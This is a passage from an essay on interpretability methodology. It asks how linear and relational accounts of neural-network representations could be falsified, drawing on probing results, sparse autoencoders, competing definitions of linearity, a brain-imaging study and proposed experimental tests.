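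Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They raise the question of which layer represents parts of speech better, and a defender of the hypothesis who needed one layer or the other could cite the score that favoured it. *Parasite Features* recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail. This is sensible advice for finding out how a network works, but it also means that a failure with a simple map never has to count against the hypothesis.

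A revision made after a disappointing result still deserves to be taken seriously if it leads to a definite prediction that can be tested. Relabelling the Othello stones as "mine" and "yours" was one such revision, and it led to a prediction about the network that interventions could test. A defender who switches from ancestry to domestication should likewise have to predict something new, such as that "goat" will be closer to "dog" than "jackal" is.

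If researchers stated their choices before running a test, readers could tell whether the hypothesis had predicted the result or been adjusted afterwards to fit it. For the animals, they might predict that the more recently two of 60 listed animals shared an ancestor, the higher the cosine similarity between their representations at layer 10 of a named model. They would also specify the sentences in which the animals appear, the correlation that counts as success, and a control that shuffles pets only among pets and wild animals only among wild animals. For the use claim, they would name an intervention and the change it should produce in the model's answers.

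If the correlation was then too low, the defender couldn't switch to distances, pick the best of 32 layers or reinterpret the result as being about domestication. Each of these would be a new claim, which might be true but would need new data. A defender could still commit in advance to a bad measure, such as one that would succeed with any ordered series, so having a control is as important as stating the choices beforehand.

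Even this would test only the specific claim. The general hypothesis is that networks represent *some* relations by arrangement, and no number of failures can refute that, because there is always another relation or network to try. To be falsifiable, the general claim would have to include how often arrangement should succeed, for example for at least half of a published list of 50 relations in a named set of models.

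## Are linear accounts easier to falsify, and what tests would separate the two?

The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that *some* features are directions. The relational hypothesis has the same awkward "some" in it. Lee and colleagues argue that this word protects the weak form from refutation, because a defender can respond to any failure by saying that the feature wasn't one of the "some". They consider the weak form the most difficult version to handle, despite its name.

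Taken literally, though, the weak form has already passed its test. One good example is enough to show that such directions exist, and there are several, including those for refusal and the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee and colleagues ask how long we should keep calling it a hypothesis. In practice, researchers rely on the stronger assumption that the next feature they study will also be a direction. Examples of other features and results from older models do little to support this. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers gather evidence.

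The strong form is easier to falsify. Lee and colleagues state it as the claim that *all* features are directions, so a single counterexample refutes it. They list several besides the circles of days and months. One recurrent network stores the position of a token in concentric layers, and some language models place numbers or the chemical elements on spirals. But the original wording in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* was "all (or the vast majority of)", which a handful of exceptions can't refute. To test that version, we would need a list of features drawn up without knowing how the network stores them, and a threshold for what counts as a vast majority.

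Nobody seems to defend an equally strong relational hypothesis, on which networks represent all relations by arrangement. Linear accounts are easier to falsify in this respect, because a few well-chosen experiments could undermine at least one version of them.

### Missing features and redefined features

Defenders of the strong form can still explain away failures, for example by saying that the missing feature exists but is too rare to find. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes a sparse autoencoder that found 13 million features in one of the company's models. These included features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah took this to suggest that the model had at least a hundred times as many features, most of them rarer than the ones already found. He compared the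 missing features to dark matter. Some might be impossible to find with any practical method.

Lewis Smith objects that this inference assumes the strong form. The model's knowledge of a coffee shop implies a hidden direction only if directions are the only way to store knowledge. Smith's alternative comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can represent something tacitly, through how it behaves as a whole. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it has searched through many continuations. The program in some sense knows that the move is better, but it may not record the reasons anywhere. If language models know some things this way, no autoencoder will find directions for them, and a believer in the strong form could keep attributing that failure to rarity.

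Autoencoders can also succeed regardless of the format the network uses. Smith points out that a large enough autoencoder could reconstruct all the activation vectors in its data perfectly by learning a separate direction for every example.

Another way to explain away a failure is to redefine the feature, as in the Othello case, where linear probes did badly on black and white stones but very well on "mine" and "yours". We can see how one network could produce both results. Suppose it has one direction for whether a stone belongs to the player to move and another for which player that is:

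| Stone | Player to move | "Mine" reading | "Black to move" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | 1 | 1 |
| white | white | 1 | −1 |
| white | black | −1 | 1 |
| black | white | −1 | −1 |

The black stones are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), opposite corners of a square, and the white stones are at the other two corners. No straight line has both black stones on one side and both white stones on the other, so a linear probe for colour will get at least one of the four cases wrong. Colour can still be computed from the two readings, because their product is 1 for black and −1 for white. The linear probe for colour fails even though both of the network's features are directions.

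Being black is a property of a stone, but this network would have no direction for it. A defender of the strong form has to say that colour isn't one of the features the network uses. That reply makes the strong form true by definition unless we can tell which features a network uses without first checking which ones are directions.

Smith avoids this problem by calling the directions "atoms" and keeping the word "feature" for properties of the input, so the strong form can be wrong. Smith suggests that good evidence against it would be a structure that clearly plays a part in the network's algorithm but is hard to describe in terms of directions.

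### A broader definition of linearity

Olah responded to the discovery of the circles by revising the definition. The original statement, Olah writes, ran together two claims. One is that each feature is one-dimensional, and the other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah now reserves "linear representation" for the second claim, which has two parts:

- **Composition as addition:** when several features are present, their vectors add up.
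- **Intensity as scaling:** making a feature stronger lengthens its vector without turning it.

A feature can then have any number of dimensions. Engels and colleagues made the same distinction when they changed the title of their 2024 paper on circular features from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

The new definition also covers the circles. In the earlier example of the seasons, spring was at (1, 0) and summer at (0, 1). If scaling a vector changes only how strongly a feature is present, (2, 0) must mean spring more strongly, the centre of the circle must mean no season, and only a change of angle should change the season. This fits well with the finding that uncertainty about the day moves a vector towards the centre of the circle.

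The onion representation is harder for a linear account to accommodate. If distance from the centre encodes a token's position, then lengthening a vector changes which position it represents, so the claim that scaling a vector changes a feature's intensity fails. A defender of the linear account could reply that position is a kind of intensity, but this would be another redefinition.

Spirals show how much freedom the linear account still has. Suppose a network puts the number 3 at (1, 0) and, after a full turn of a flat spiral, puts 13 at (2, 0). Doubling the vector for 3 gives the vector for 13, so the spiral fails the requirement that scaling a vector change only a feature's intensity. But Olah also allows the zero point to be shifted by a constant. If we measure from (0, −1), the two vectors become (1, 1) and (2, 1), which point in different directions, so the spiral passes. We can nearly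 always find such a zero point for a limited set of points.

The definition therefore rules out very little unless researchers fix the zero point in advance, for example at the average activation vector. They would also need to lengthen and shorten the vectors inside the running network and check that the output changed only in strength. Olah accepts that if representations aren't linear even in this sense, "it's back to the drawing board" for much of interpretability.

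The broader definition also makes the linear and relational accounts harder to tell apart. It allows the angles between points within a feature to carry meaning, so a circle whose angles matched the time between months would satisfy both accounts. Finding more circles and curves would be further evidence against one-dimensional features, but it wouldn't favour the relational account over linearity as Olah now defines it.

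Even composition as addition is ambiguous, because it describes how a network stores features, not how easily they can be read. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a network adds the vector (1, 0) when a text is about a cat and (1, 1) when the text is happy. A probe along (1, 0) would detect both features, while a probe along (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction that stores it.

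Garg and colleagues prove that when there are more features than neurons, the number of neurons needed depends on how the features are read. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once if we allow any method of reading, but roughly with the square of that number if we allow only linear probes. A network could therefore store its features as a perfect sum of directions and every linear probe could still fail. A failed probe refutes the claim that the feature is linearly readable, but does not necessarily refute the claim that the network stores it linearly.

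### Perfect separation in many dimensions

A successful linear probe can be just as misleading. There are 16 ways to sort the four corners of a square into two labelled groups, including the two ways that leave one group empty. A straight line can produce all of them except the two that put opposite corners together, as in the Othello example. If we lift one corner off the page, so that the four points no longer lie in a plane, a flat surface can produce all 16.

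More generally, in a space with *d* dimensions, a linear boundary can separate up to *d* + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points are in special positions. In a layer with 1,024 neurons, a linear boundary can therefore perfectly separate about a thousand examples, even if we label them by tossing a coin.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared 200 mathematical problems with 200 factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model whose activation vectors have 1,024 entries. With fewer examples than entries, some direction was almost bound to separate the two groups, so Nabi tested a linear probe on examples left out of the fitting. The probe classified 99.75% of these correctly. With random labels, it scored 48.75%, close to chance.

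Testing on held-out examples solves the problem of having too many dimensions, but it doesn't show which feature the probe has found. A classifier given only the words in each question got 96% right, so the probe may have been detecting words typical of mathematical problems rather than a difference between reasoning and recall. Nabi therefore claims only that the two groups of tasks are separable.

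Nabi also examined the model after further training with reinforcement learning. A new probe separated the two groups just as well, but the average cosine similarity between the old and new probe directions was only 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. The line between the averages of the two groups had turned by about the same amount, which suggests that the probes didn't differ only because many directions can perfectly separate 400 examples in 1,024 dimensions.

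Some direction therefore still separated these tasks after the training, but the claim that one particular direction does so failed. This second claim is more useful to anyone who wants to keep steering a model as its training continues, and it is also easier to refute. The relational account also raises the question of whether the arrangement of the 400 examples stayed the same while the direction turned. Nabi leaves a full comparison of this kind to future work.

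A linear probe can even find a feature that a network arguably doesn't have. Suppose four neurons stand for "red circle", "red square", "green circle" and "green square". A probe that adds the first two neurons' activations will detect red perfectly. An essay on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses such a code and argues that we shouldn't say it has a "red" feature. New combinations would help distinguish the two cases. If the network later learned about red triangles and gave them a fifth neuron, the old probe would miss them, whereas a network with a genuine direction for red would probably reuse it.

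### The survey's definition

*What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on the linear representation hypothesis, describes giving up on deciding whether it was true and trying instead to work out what it meant, because the literature contained at least three versions. One common division separates the claim that pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ by a shared direction, the claim that a linear probe can measure a feature, and the claim that adding a vector can change it.

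Lee and colleagues propose a definition that replaces the general hypothesis with many specific ones. To make a claim, we first have to fix:

- the model, *M*
- the location in the model, *l*
- the distribution of inputs, *D*
- the feature, which consists of the values it can take, a rule *y* that gives the correct value for each input, a loss ℓ that measures how bad an error is, and a tolerance ε.

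Let emb(*x*) be the activation vector for input *x* at the chosen location. The formation claim is that there are some weights *W* and a constant *b* for which

average of ℓ(*W* emb(*x*) + *b*, *y*(*x*)) ≤ ε

where the average is over inputs drawn from *D*. The use claim requires a linear representation that meets this condition and a specified intervention on it. The model uses the representation if replacing the original activation vector with the altered one produces the corresponding change in its output.

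For the Othello network, the location could be the fourth layer, and *D* could be positions from ordinary games. If each error counts as 1 and the tolerance is 0.02, "mine or yours" passes with a loss of 0.01, while "black or white" fails with a loss between 0.25 and 0.38. The results no longer conflict, because they test separate claims.

The location matters because evidence from one layer often doesn't carry over to another. Lee and colleagues note that the main theoretical arguments for linearity apply only to the last layer. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in middle layers, and several of the non-linear counterexamples come from the last layer. The inputs also matter, since one study of gender used pairs like "king" and "queen" while another used sentences about nurses, and a result for one needn't hold for the other.

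The definition is much easier to test than the slogan, but the result can still depend on the choice of values and loss. Suppose we number the seasons 1 to 4 and try to read these numbers from the circle. The best linear reading gives 1.5 for both spring and summer and 3.5 for both autumn and winter, so it fails if we need to tell all four apart. If we instead treat the seasons as four categories, give each its own direction and pick the one with the highest reading, we get every season right. The same circle can therefore pass or fail the definition used by Lee and colleagues, who list circles as counterexamples to linearity.

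The definition has two other gaps. It sets a tolerance for formation but none for use, so we don't know how many interventions have to work. The capital-city vector, for example, had no effect in 37% of cases. The definition also doesn't require controls, so a probe could meet the formation condition just because the wording of the input reveals the answer, as may have happened in Nabi's experiment.

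Lee and colleagues are also sceptical of relying on statistical significance alone. If activation vectors fit a set of labels better than random vectors do, that rules out random vectors, but many structures other than linear ones might remain possible.

### A matching definition for relations

We can write a relational definition in the same form, but it requires more choices. We keep the model, location, distribution of inputs, loss and tolerance, and add the parts of the earlier formal version: a set of items, the rule *h* that gives each item its vector, the relation *R* between items and the matching relation *S* between vectors. We also have to choose the distance measure that *S* uses, including any subspace in which we measure distance.

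The formation claim is that

average of ℓ(*S*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)), *R*(*x*, *y*)) ≤ ε

over pairs of items that played no part in choosing *S*. To compare two domains, such as water and temperature, we also fix which items correspond. The claim is then that the distances in one domain correlate with the matching distances in the other by at least a stated amount, and by more than they do for named control domains.

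Testing the use claim requires two interventions. The first changes *S* between two vectors while leaving the items' other named features alone. If the claim is right, the model's answer should change in the way expected from *R*. The second moves the vectors without changing *S*, and the answer should stay the same.

The choice of items can matter as much as the choice of measure. In an earlier example, dog was at (2, 4), wolf at (3, 6) and cat at (4, 4). The dog is more closely related to the wolf than to the cat, but its vector is closer to the cat's. The Spearman correlation between how distantly the three animals are related and the distances between their vectors is −0.5. If we add a salmon at (20, 4), the correlation rises to 0.80, even though the dog's vector is still closer to the cat's than to the wolf's. The correlation rises because the salmon adds three large distances that are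 easy to get right. A researcher who chose the animals after seeing the vectors could therefore change the result substantially.

These extra choices give a defender of the relational account more ways to explain away a failure. But if we fix those choices in advance, the relational claim can be stricter than the linear one. The linear definition lets us search for whatever weights *W* work best. With 60 animals and thousands of dimensions, some set of weights would fit any labels we gave them. The relational claim has to hold for all 1,770 pairs those animals form, with nothing left to adjust. This advantage disappears if we learn the subspace from the data, as the structural probe for grammatical trees does.

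The linear hypothesis is easier to falsify as a general claim because it has a strong form. For specific claims, which account is easier to falsify depends on how much each leaves to be fitted or chosen afterwards.

### A precedent from brain imaging

Neuroscientists have faced a similar choice between accounts of relations. *Distributed Code for Semantic Relations Predicts Neural Similarity during Analogical Reasoning*, by Chiang, Peng and colleagues, tested several accounts on the same data. The researchers scanned the brains of 16 people as they judged whether two pairs of words, such as "old/young" and "hot/cold", had the same relation. The 144 word pairs covered three kinds of relation: similarity, contrast, and cause or purpose.

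The researchers compared four models of what the brain might encode when someone reads a pair:

- the vectors for the two words placed end to end, with no record of their relation
- the difference between the two vectors
- the general type of relation, such as "contrast", and nothing else
- a set of scores for how well the pair fits each of 79 relations, computed by a program called BART.

Each model predicts how different the brain's responses to any two word pairs should be. For 144 pairs, this gives 10,296 predictions. Chiang and colleagues measured the differences in brain activity while people read the first pair, and calculated their Spearman correlation with each model's predictions. Only BART's predictions correlated significantly, mainly in the left parietal lobe. BART also did significantly better than each of the other models in roughly the same areas.

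BART had an advantage, however, because it had learned each relation from about 20 labelled examples, while the difference vectors had no such training. The difference vectors solved only 58% of the analogies, compared with 82% for both BART and the human participants. The brain may still use differences, and the result may show only that it responds to relations that this particular set of word vectors fails to capture.

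Other brain studies support the view that relations are represented as differences. In *Analogy-Related Information Can Be Accessed by Simple Addition and Subtraction*, Wu, Anderson and colleagues (2022) recovered information about analogies by adding and subtracting people's patterns of brain activity for single words, even though the participants weren't doing an analogy task.

BART gives each word pair its own vector, with an entry for each relation, so it is closer to the view that relations have their own directions. Its success therefore doesn't support the relational account of neural networks either. The study is more useful as an example of how to run a test. Chiang and colleagues gave every model the same word pairs and compared the predictions with the brain data in the same way. They also included a model with no relations, to check whether the meanings of the individual words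 could explain the result.

Researchers could do the same with activation vectors by writing down the distances each account predicts before looking at the network. They would need to choose relations for which the predictions differ. A tree of animals would not work, because a sum of ancestor features and an arrangement of animals predict the same distances.

### Predictions that would separate the accounts

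The table lists four tests, using water and temperature as the main example. "Shared directions" is the view that both domains use the same direction for "warmer". "Arrangement" is the view that each domain has its own directions and the network relates them by their matching patterns.

| Test | Shared directions predict | Arrangement predicts | What would refute each | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
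| Remove any direction the domains share, then compare their arrangements | The agreement disappears | The agreement remains | Shared directions: strong agreement remains. Arrangement: it falls to the level of shuffled labels | In part. Cowley and colleagues found agreement with little shared direction |
| Predict items left out of the fitting | A "warmer" direction fitted to water ranks new temperatures correctly | That direction fails, but distances among water words predict distances to new temperatures | Shared directions: the ranking is no better than chance. Arrangement: the predicted distances are no better than shuffled ones | For linear maps within a relation, yes. Between domains, apparently not |
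| Compare water with an unrelated ordered series, such as prices | Little agreement, unless prices share the direction too | Water agrees with temperature much more than with prices | Shared directions: temperature still agrees more after we remove what it shares with water. Arrangement: prices agree just as well | Apparently not |
| Change the arrangement but keep each item's named features | The model's comparisons stay the same | The model's comparisons change | Shared directions: the comparisons change as predicted. Arrangement: they don't change | Apparently not in this form |

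The first three tests can't rule out linear maps, because a network that used a rotation to map one domain to the other would also have matching arrangements. Only the fourth tests how the network uses the vectors, rather than where they are.

In the first test, we need to limit how many directions we remove. In a space with thousands of dimensions, matching pairs will always seem to share a few directions by chance, and if we remove enough of them, nothing will be left to compare. One solution is to find the shared direction using half of the items, remove it from the other half, and check whether the arrangements of items in the second half still agree.

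The second test is the strictest for the shared-direction account, because a direction fitted only to water words can't have been adjusted to fit temperatures. A failure could still be due to a poor estimate of the direction, so we should first check that it ranks new water words correctly.

The third test would take the least work, since Cowley and colleagues already have a method for the comparison. Prices would need the same number of items and similar spacing, or a difference in shape could explain the result. Several unrelated series would be better than one, because prices and temperatures are both numbers and a model might treat them alike.

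For the fourth test, suppose that a model places three animals as follows, and that the first two entries stand for size and tameness while the third has no known meaning:

| Animal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 4, 0) | (2, 4, 0) |
| wolf | (4, 4, 0) | (4, 4, 3) |
| cat | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |

Before the change, the dog is 2 units from the wolf and 3 from the cat, and the model's answer is that a dog is more like a wolf. Adding 3 to the wolf's third entry increases its distance from the dog to about 3.6 but doesn't change any animal's size or tameness. The answer should therefore still be the wolf if the model compares only those two features, but switch to the cat if it compares the distances between whole vectors.

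A change of answer could also mean that the edit damaged the wolf's vector. As a control, we can add 3 to the third entry for all three animals. This leaves every distance unchanged, so the model should choose the wolf again. If it gives some other answer, the problem is probably the edit itself.

A defender of the linear account could still say that the third entry carries a feature we hadn't thought of, such as wildness, so we have to list the features before the test. Defenders of the relational account also have to specify where they measure distance. If they measure it only along the directions for size and tameness, we can't change the arrangement without changing those features. The two accounts then make the same predictions, and this test can't separate them.
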